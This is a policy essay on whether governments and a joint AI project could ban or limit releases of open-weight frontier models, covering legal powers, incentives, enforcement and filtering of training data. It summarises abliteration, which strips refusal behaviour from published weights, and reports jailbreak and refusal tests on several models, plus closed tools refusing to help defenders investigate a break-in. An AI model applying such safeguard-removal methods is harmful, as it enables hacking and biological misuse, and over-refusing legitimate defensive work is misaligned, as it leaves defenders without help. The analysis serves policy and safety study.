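Britain may already have enough power. Its Export Control Act 2002 normally protects the freedom to publish information, but ministers may restrict that freedom when necessary, and only as far as necessary. They could therefore issue an order that lists dangerous weights and removes the public-domain exclusion for them. A court could cancel the order if it breached Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but could only declare an act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that Britain had no specific framework for open-weight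 models and expected an AI bill that year, but the government has still not introduced one.

Japan's strongest power to forbid open-weight releases is the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, under which exporters need permission to send listed technology abroad. The trade ministry's rules exempt transfers made to publish the technology, so the ministry would have to add model weights to the list and narrow that exemption. The main obstacle is Article 21 of the constitution, which bans censorship outright. In 1984 the Supreme Court defined censorship narrowly, as officials systematically examining expression before publication to suppress what they consider improper. Testing whether a model can break into networks may fall outside that definition. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 would not help much, because it contains no penalties.

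South Korea can block exports of designated "national core technologies", even those developed without public money. To use this power against open weights, the government would have to designate frontier models and persuade a court that publishing weights counts as an export. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for very large models, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The constitution forbids licensing or censorship of speech, and in 1996 the Constitutional Court struck down the official review of films before release on that ground. If judges treated weights as speech, penalties after publication would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a licensing requirement.

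Canada's cabinet can add items to its export control list under the Export and Import Permits Act, including to carry out an agreement with other governments. The act covers disclosing technology abroad "in any manner", which is broad enough to include online publication, but the list has the usual exclusion for technology in the public domain. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression but allows limits that pass a proportionality test much like Europe's. Parliament could override that protection for five years at a time. A federal AI bill would have let a minister order companies to stop offering systems that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, but it lapsed in January 2025. Canada has since proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, according to Uuk.

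No court in these places has ruled on a ban on publishing weights, so the last two columns of the table are estimates for the same narrow and broad bans as above.

| Member | Strongest existing power | Main legal obstacle | Narrow ban | Broad ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Emergency order under the AI Act | The order needs a breach of the Act and may exceed the Commission's powers | Probably lawful with new legislation | Probably fails |
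| Britain | Order under the Export Control Act 2002 | The act's necessity test and Article 10 | Probably lawful by order | Doubtful by order; an act of Parliament would stand |
| Japan | Permission for technology exports | Constitutional ban on censorship | Probably lawful if officials test abilities, not ideas | Doubtful |
| South Korea | Control of national core technologies | Constitutional ban on licensing speech | Uncertain; penalties are safer than licences | Probably fails |
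| Canada | Cabinet order adding weights to the export list | Charter protection of expression | Probably lawful | Doubtful unless Parliament overrides the Charter |

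## Would members keep to a ban on domestic releases?

Even if courts upheld a ban on publishing weights, a later government could repeal it or stop enforcing it. Under a ban, a member's own companies lose users, who can switch to foreign open models. In return, the member gets a lower floor, but only if its own developers would otherwise have set it.

### What each member gains and loses

Let *B* be what a member would gain by letting its companies publish, including users, cloud income and recruits. Let *V* be the value to that member of the lower floor that its own ban produces, and *P* the penalty it expects for breaking its promise. It has reason to keep the ban as long as

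*V* + *P* > *B*

In late 2026, *V* was close to zero for the United States. Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 337 and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, 323. The best closed model scored 368. The table shows what the floor would have been on 3 December if one of the two countries had stopped its developers from publishing before then and developers elsewhere had carried on as they did.

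| Who had banned publication | Best open model | Score | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 93 days |
| The United States only | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 93 days |
| China only | Ergo | 323 | 177 days |

By this measure, an American ban would have had no effect, while a Chinese ban would have set the floor back by 84 days. A single index misses some differences between models, such as Ergo's better results than Kimi's on Amazon's private business tasks. But the worries about open models concern hacking and biology, and an American ban makes sense on those grounds only where an American model would be the most dangerous one available.

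*B* also depends on what other countries do. If China and all the other members stopped publishing, a company that carried on would have the best free model in the world and attract everyone who wants to run a model on their own computers. The reward for breaking the ban would therefore grow if the ban succeeded. If the ban wasn't working, it would be hard to defend, because voters and companies could see that they were giving something up for no benefit.

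A ban would burden members very unevenly. New Zealand has no developer near the frontier, so it would give up almost nothing by agreeing to one. The United States and France would give up the most, and a joint project would struggle to punish either.

### Who wants to keep publication legal

The US government has encouraged American open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In August 2026 it drew up a secret framework for testing advanced models that left out open-weight models, according to three people who spoke to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models") adds that open models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

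The administration's enthusiasm has limits. The national security technology strategy it published the same month names 15 critical areas but never mentions open weights (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026). Congress has been more active. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

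Some AI and technology companies have also organised to defend openness. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed a letter defending open weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). A few days later, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, Cisco, Dell, IBM, Salesforce and others. The alliance argues that defenders need models they can inspect and adapt, and that relying on one closed supplier creates a single point of failure.

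Its main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face's staff instead ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on their own hardware to sift through more than 17,000 actions. The incident is good evidence that closed tools can fail defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence against a ban, because a closed developer could give verified defenders a less restricted version.

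Non-profit groups and business customers have also argued for open models. In September the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backed a statement from a university-led forum calling for more American open models, on the grounds that they lower costs and give users local control. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, also citing lower costs (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

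Many of these companies make money when models are free. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a start-up that published its first open model in October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic could gain from a ban on their free competitors, though staying out of a coalition doesn't mean they want a ban. An American president who proposed one would therefore face a divided industry in which the companies with the most to lose are already organised.

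France's interest is concentrated in one company, Mistral, in which the state investment bank Bpifrance has invested. In November 2023, after Mistral lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding obligations for such models in the AI Act. The Netherlands, one of the founders in MacAskill's plan, has a smaller interest in Mistral because the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, bought about 11% of it in September 2025. France is not one of those founders, so it could stay outside the project and keep it legal for Mistral to publish its models there. If France joined, it would have to restrict its national champion, even though Mistral's models trail Kimi K3.1 Pro and so don't set the floor, meaning the level of capability anyone can get from open weights.

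### The security case

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, probably the best-known advocate of keeping weights private, has compared publishing those of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. The most detailed recent evidence comes from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which spent seven months investigating Chinese models with the House's select committee on China. According to their report, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Users can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. The committees also cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the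 attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

This is a serious case against letting anyone publish such models, but all three examples involve Chinese models, which an American publication ban would not have stopped. The committees' recommendations begin with building an American open-weight alternative, because they think companies choose Chinese models for lack of a competitive American one. They do not ask for a ban. Simon Hedlin also wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, so that it doesn't leave the field to China (Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

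The American politicians most alarmed by open models therefore want more domestic releases, at least for now. That could change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their models or an American open model became the best at hacking, because an American ban would then limit the capabilities that anyone can get from open models.

### Where a government could stop a release

Anyone can detect a public release within minutes, because the publisher wants people to find it. By then thousands of people may have copies, so a government that wants to prevent publication has to act at an earlier stage.

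1. **Training.** A government could require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs. By Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, so about 2,000 of them could do the job in 12 weeks. The United States has the equivalent of over a million. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres could easily miss such a run.
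2. **Storage.** Once training ends, the developer could keep the weights on guarded servers, log everyone who opens the files and limit how much data can leave. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which fill roughly 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. A home internet connection of 100 megabits a second could copy that in about a day, whereas a cap of 10 gigabytes a day on outgoing data would stretch the theft to 110 days. These measures work against thieves and careless staff, but not against a company that has decided to publish.
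3. **Hosting.** Sites such as Hugging Face could hold very large uploads until the developer shows that it has permission. This would catch most companies. A determined publisher could use a file-sharing network or ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent site in China.
4. **After release.** Fines and orders to hosting companies would reduce commercial use and deter the next publisher, but private copies would remain.

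Large companies would almost certainly obey a clear law, so checks at the hosting stage would mostly catch mistakes. The government would have to rely on the first two stages against anonymous groups and departing employees.

### What PGP and LLaMA show

People who doubt that such controls can work often mention PGP, a free program for encrypting email that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in June 1991. Copies reached other countries within days, although American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had printed the source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a later version and rebuilt the program from it. American software companies complained of losing sales to foreign rivals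 who faced no such rules, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls.

PGP is a good political precedent because a unilateral control lost support at home once foreign products were as good, and American open-weight developers faced the same kind of competition by late 2026. The comparison works poorly for the technology, though. One programmer could write PGP, it fitted on a floppy disk, and anyone with a home computer could run and improve it. A near-frontier model costs perhaps $200 million to train, and the largest ones need a server to run. A government could never have found every programmer able to write an encryption program, but it has a much better chance of finding every organisation able to train such a model.

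The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 shows how fast weights can spread. By 3 March, a week after Meta announced the model, someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. A week later, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

The leak is weaker evidence of how well a developer could protect weights if it tried, because Meta had sent copies to many people outside the company, and any of them could pass the files on. In January 2024, an employee of a customer with early access leaked a Mistral model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't hand out copies of their leading models, and nobody has published the weights of those models. A ban would work better if it covered limited sharing with researchers and customers as well as public release.

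Both precedents also involved software that did little immediate harm. Governments might police a model that could shut down a power grid far more aggressively than they policed email encryption or an early chatbot.

### Making the promise believable

A publication ban is easy to break because the developer already has the weights and only has to upload them once. A limit on training outside the project would give the other members much more warning. A company would need chips, electricity and several months to break that limit, so inspectors could object before there was anything to publish. Forethought's draft treaty takes this approach. Members with permission to train above its computing threshold would also have to accept supervision to check that the model can't meaningfully automate AI research.

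The threshold is too high to stop a member's companies from training and publishing a model near the floor. If the threshold were low enough to cover such models, inspectors would have to monitor many more companies, and more companies would lobby against the deal. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would lose little from a publication ban, would have strong reasons to oppose a training limit. MacAskill tries to reduce this opposition by having the project hire one or more companies to develop its models and by letting companies buy equity. Companies that won contracts would probably support the treaty, but their rivals might not.

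Penalties for publishing a model would be easier to design than penalties for most other forms of cheating. A penalty deters a state that expects to escape detection nine times out of ten only if it is at least ten times the state's gain. Since everyone notices a public release, the penalty for one need only be somewhat larger than the gain, provided the members impose it.

Members might not keep to the ban. Forethought's draft treats enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could use its 52% of the votes to veto any penalty against itself. The European Union has had the same trouble with its limits on government deficits. The rules provided for fines, but imposing them required a vote, and in November 2003 finance ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany, the two largest economies in the euro area. In 2011 the Union reversed the voting rule for euro countries,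 so that most penalties took effect unless a large majority objected, but in 2016 it still set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero.

A joint project would do better with penalties that need no vote. Each member could deposit money with a neutral bank, which would pay it to the others if a company on that member's territory published a forbidden model. The treaty should impose the penalty even if the government said the model was stolen, because otherwise a government could deliberately allow a leak and blame a thief. A member that broke the ban could also lose its right under the draft to buy advanced chips, though this would be an unconvincing threat against the United States, whose companies design most of them. MacAskill would give the leaders of all founding countries kill switches for the project's data centres. These would protect members against a country that seized the project's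 models, but shutting down everyone's AI would be a disproportionate response to one company publishing a model.

America's recent record gives the other members a reason to insist on a treaty and a statute. The 2025 export controls on closed weights lasted about four months, and those on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks. Officials imposed both by executive action, which they or their successors could undo just as quickly.

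Members may be most likely to keep the narrow ban, which covers only models more dangerous than anything people can already download. It would burden them very little while Chinese models led. Amazon could have published Ergo as long as Ergo was no better than existing open models at hacking or biology. The ban would become a burden only when a member's model was about to give the public more capability in a dangerous field than it already had, and *V* would then no longer be zero. By contrast, a ban on all near-frontier releases would probably collapse within a year or two if strong Chinese models kept appearing.

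### Limits on using foreign open models

A member could also protect its companies by restricting foreign models at home. If American customers couldn't use Kimi, American developers would lose fewer customers by not publishing, and *B* would fall. These restrictions would barely lower the floor, because criminals would ignore them.

The United States has several proposals of this kind, none of which would ban Chinese models from the whole market. Zhou describes the first two in the table. The House passed its version of the annual defence bill and a Senate committee approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but neither was law in mid-October. Smalley (2026) summarises the House committees' recommendations in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Reuters revealed the disclosure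 plan in November (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act | Stop federal agencies from using Chinese models, or buying software built on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Stop the Defense Department from using models from at least ten Chinese companies, or models derived from them | Part of a bill that had not become law by mid-October |
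| House committees' report | Keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure | Recommendation of 20 November |
| Disclosure plan | Make companies such as Airbnb say on their websites which Chinese models they use | Under discussion in the administration |

Other likely members have mostly restricted apps. In early 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, Italy's privacy regulator moved to block its chatbot, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. The Italian and South Korean regulators acted because of how DeepSeek handled users' personal data. That concern largely disappears when a company runs the downloaded weights on its own server.

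Restrictions based on a model's origin are the hardest part to enforce. The House committees point out that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without revealing where it came from. They recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product, which would help when suppliers are honest. Section 1651 is meant to close the gap by covering models "substantially derived" from a banned one through further training, distillation, compression or merging. Under a strict reading, it would also exclude many American open models, since most of the large ones published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models.

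Zhou expects the procurement rules to discourage the use of Chinese models well beyond the government, because suppliers may not want to maintain separate versions of their products. That would protect American developers somewhat, but private companies with no government business could still use Kimi. A general ban would protect the developers much better but be far more unpopular. Companies that had to switch from GLM-5.2 to an equally capable closed model would pay about 2.5 times as much per task, by AISI's figures. If developers in their own country couldn't release open models either, these companies would have no free model to use instead. The companies now lobbying for open models would gain many new allies, unless the joint project offered businesses in member countries a comparable model at cost.

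## Should outside developers be asked to withhold dangerous models, and would they?

A ban that binds only the members leaves Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek free to publish their models. A joint project could still ask outside developers, or their governments, to withhold models that are unusually good at hacking or biology. Because this would mean asking outsiders to let only the project's members have those abilities, the project would need to justify the request well and offer something worthwhile in return.

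### The case for leaving open models alone

Even AISI, which tests open models because of the danger they pose, lists substantial benefits of releasing them. An organisation can run an open model without sending any data to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular task. The developer can't alter or retire the model afterwards. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is possible only with the weights.

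*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the July 2026 industry letter defending open weights had grown to 235 signatories by early August, with OpenAI among the later ones. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. According to AI News's summary, they also argue that open weights let customers avoid being locked in to one supplier's prices and plans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in reply about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

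The most important argument for a joint project to consider concerns power. When a reader objected that a multilateral project would struggle to stop its technology from spreading, Rose Hadshar of Forethought replied that some diffusion might be good because it reduces the concentration of power. The United States would hold most of the votes in MacAskill's design, so a country outside the project would have good reason to want a model that the US government could not switch off.

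Open models give only partial protection, though. A country without chips can't do much with the largest ones, and models half a year behind the frontier may be much less capable than the best ones if AI research speeds up. Open models protect outsiders fairly well against a supplier that raises its prices or closes their accounts, but much less against a government with far stronger military AI.

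### What happens to the safeguards

Once a model's weights are published, users can run it without the filters and monitoring a closed developer would apply. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse certain requests, and users can remove that too. In a method called abliteration, they compare the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, find the pattern associated with refusal, and edit the weights to suppress it. According to the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), thousands of models altered by this or other methods are already in circulation.

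GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests inconsistently even before anyone tampered with it. In CAISI's tests, it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI varied only the prompts, not the weights, so its results understate how easily someone with the weights could misuse the model.

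The non-profit SaferAI got a starker result. GLM-5.2 refused none of the group's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mostly because of stated bad intentions rather than the dangerous work itself.

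Closed models also have vulnerabilities. The same article reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The models' developers can patch these vulnerabilities for every user.

Closed models that refuse too many requests can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it couldn't get closed tools to help investigate a break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Papadatos seems right about hospitals. But most of the benefits of openness come from models with no exceptional ability in hacking or biology, so the project could ask developers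 to withhold only the few dangerous ones. It would then owe outside defenders some access to tools as good as those withheld.

### What the offer of good standing is worth

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought includes an offer to countries that stay outside the project. A country is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, and has not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it can buy cheap access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty, and to give it a fair share of any newly valuable resources. Countries that don't qualify lose all AI-related trade with members.

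The profit share would be small for a large country and would appeal most to countries that have no models to withhold. Countries in good standing would share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country except the nine founders qualified, China would get about 1% of the equity. On annual profits of $50 billion, that is $500 million, a tiny fraction of what China spends on AI infrastructure. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get nearly $14 million a year, or over $1,000 per person.

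Losing AI trade would hurt China more, but the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so part of the penalty is in place. China could also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which electronics makers need, and it restricted their export during its trade dispute with the United States in 2025.

The promise about sovereignty might matter most to Beijing if it expected the project to build overwhelmingly powerful AI. But Beijing would have little reason to trust that promise. The draft requires a two-thirds majority to decide whether a country is in good standing, and the United States could block that recognition for China on its own.

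The project would have to add a condition about publication, because the offer has none and today's open developers train models well below its threshold.

### What Beijing or a laboratory might accept

A narrow request would fit policies that China already has. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts were warning in July that a change in its rules on open weights might be imminent. The draft export controls of October cite the danger that hacking tools pose to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Webster traces Beijing's insistence on both development and security to a 2014 declaration by Xi. A bargain that restricted only dangerous models would let officials claim both. However, Chinese rules have so far focused more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

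China would lose some of the goodwill it gains from free models, though not much if developers withheld only a few. It would probably insist that American companies accept the same limit and that Chinese institutes do the testing. It would be much less likely to accept a cap on training that kept its companies permanently behind. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) describes Trump and Xi preparing to discuss AI safety, so the two governments at least have a channel for such a bargain.

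Hadshar passed on another of MacAskill's ideas: bringing many countries into the project so that they have less reason to build frontier models of their own and perhaps publish them. This would be the most complete solution if China joined, but American officials who won't sell China advanced chips would be unlikely to welcome it as a part-owner of the project's models.

A private laboratory cares more about time. If Moonshot held back a new model's weights for six months, its rivals would probably have published something better by then, and few people would notice the release. Meanwhile, it could sell access to the model, but in July it had too few chips to serve even its existing customers. The project could offer such a company computing power in member countries to serve the withheld model to vetted customers. Paying the company not to publish would be riskier, because other laboratories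 could then train dangerous models in the hope of being paid too.

### Agreeing on a danger threshold

Outside developers have already accepted limits that require them to give up little. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could publish a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's best and still meet this aim.

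A fixed threshold would be clearer. Suppose the parties agreed to withhold any model that completed AISI's 32-step network attack in at least half of its attempts. That rule would have allowed the release of Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts, but not of the two most reliable closed models, which succeeded six and seven times. Ten attempts would be too few for a binding decision, because a model with a true success rate of 40% would still reach the threshold about 37% of the time. With a hundred attempts, it would do so less than 3% of the time. At AISI's estimate of $46 a run for GLM-5.2, a hundred runs would cost $4,600, a trivial amount for a company that has spent millions on training.

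Before testing a model, testers would have to remove its refusals and give it some extra training, because its users will do the same. Each government could test its own developers' models using a shared method. Once a developer had published the weights, anyone could repeat the tests, so a government that had cheated to approve a model would soon be exposed, though too late to recall the model.

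Like the narrow ban on domestic releases, the agreement would need an exit clause. If a developer outside it published a model above the threshold, the others should be free to publish models, but only up to that model's level.

### Releasing in stages

Developers have several options between publishing a model and locking it away. Özcan and colleagues propose that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain free to download. Only vetted researchers could download the weights of models above a danger threshold, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other people could experiment with these models in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the files.

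Vetted downloads are less secure than a sandbox because one careless or dishonest recipient can release the weights to everyone, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA. A sandbox avoids this but removes much of what people value in open models, including the ability to run them privately. Özcan and colleagues also discuss ways to make published weights resist tampering or to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but consider these methods immature.

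In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, Axios reported. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek. Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Although Z.ai waited two weeks, no commercial developer has yet shown that it would wait six months.

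### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer might reduce the risk of publishing a model's weights by removing hazardous documents from its training data, since a model can't reveal information it never learned. The main experiment on this is *Deep Ignorance*, which researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions published in August 2025. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first used a list of keywords and a small classifier to filter out text related to biological threats. Filtering increased the computing needed by less than 1%, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

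The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, failed after less than a tenth as much, so filtering is a large improvement on training models to refuse.

The experiment has important limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also tiny by current standards. Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-weight class, over 400 times as large. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. And 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, so a well-funded group could use far more.

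Filtering is less effective against hacking. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training text and practice tasks but kept the model's general coding skills, so someone could add the hacking skills back with further training. Z.ai reports in its description of *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on attack-building tests, so the whole gain came from later training. These skills grew faster than Z.ai expected, even though it had deliberately given the model cyber tasks to practise on. A criminal gang probably couldn't repeat that work on a model of this size, but another laboratory could.

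Even so, filtering is probably the easiest measure for outside developers to agree to, because they can still publish on time and keep nearly all their customers, and Moonshot did it without any agreement.

### What governments agreed in 2026

None of the year's main diplomatic statements asks developers to withhold weights. In September, leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They called for mandatory testing before deployment and proposed exploring an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not mention open weights, though the testing requirement would presumably apply to open-weight models too. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that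 the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, is the only one to address the subject directly. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November, including Britain, France, Mistral, Hugging Face and OpenAI. The developers acknowledged the risk of abliteration and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". They also promised to build ways of shutting down models, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

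Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is vaguer. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves the public and stays "out of the hands of bad actors". Taken literally, the last guardrail would rule out publishing a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen, but the announcement doesn't mention open weights. Britain plans to seek agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. The United States and China belong to the G20, so it is a more promising place to negotiate a danger threshold than the gatherings they stayed away from.

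### Using the lag to prepare

Even if outside developers refuse to withhold any models, the project's members still have some months to prepare before open models catch up. AISI describes open models' lag of four to seven months in hacking ability as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before everyone has the same abilities without the safeguards.

How much organisations could repair depends on how fast they work. Suppose they take *m* months on average to repair a newly discovered weakness, and the share of organisations that have finished after *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

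| Head start | Finished, if repairs average 3 months | Finished, if repairs average 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (Z.ai's delay) | 14% | 5% |
| 4 months | 74% | 36% |
| 7 months | 90% | 54% |

The averages are invented, but they show why a two-week delay achieves little on its own, and why faster repairs can help as much as a longer lag. The lag helps only people who can use the closed models. If only a few agencies could use a project's best model, hospitals and small software teams would get no benefit unless somebody searched their systems for flaws on their behalf. Outside developers can help with that search. When it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. It also offered to scan other projects' code.

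Britain has started to pay for preparation, with an extra £500 million in its latest budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government also plans to make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Defenders need much more time in biology than in software. Software companies can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which is longer than any recent estimate of the lag. A joint project negotiating with outside developers would therefore do best to press hardest on biology, where filtering also works best.
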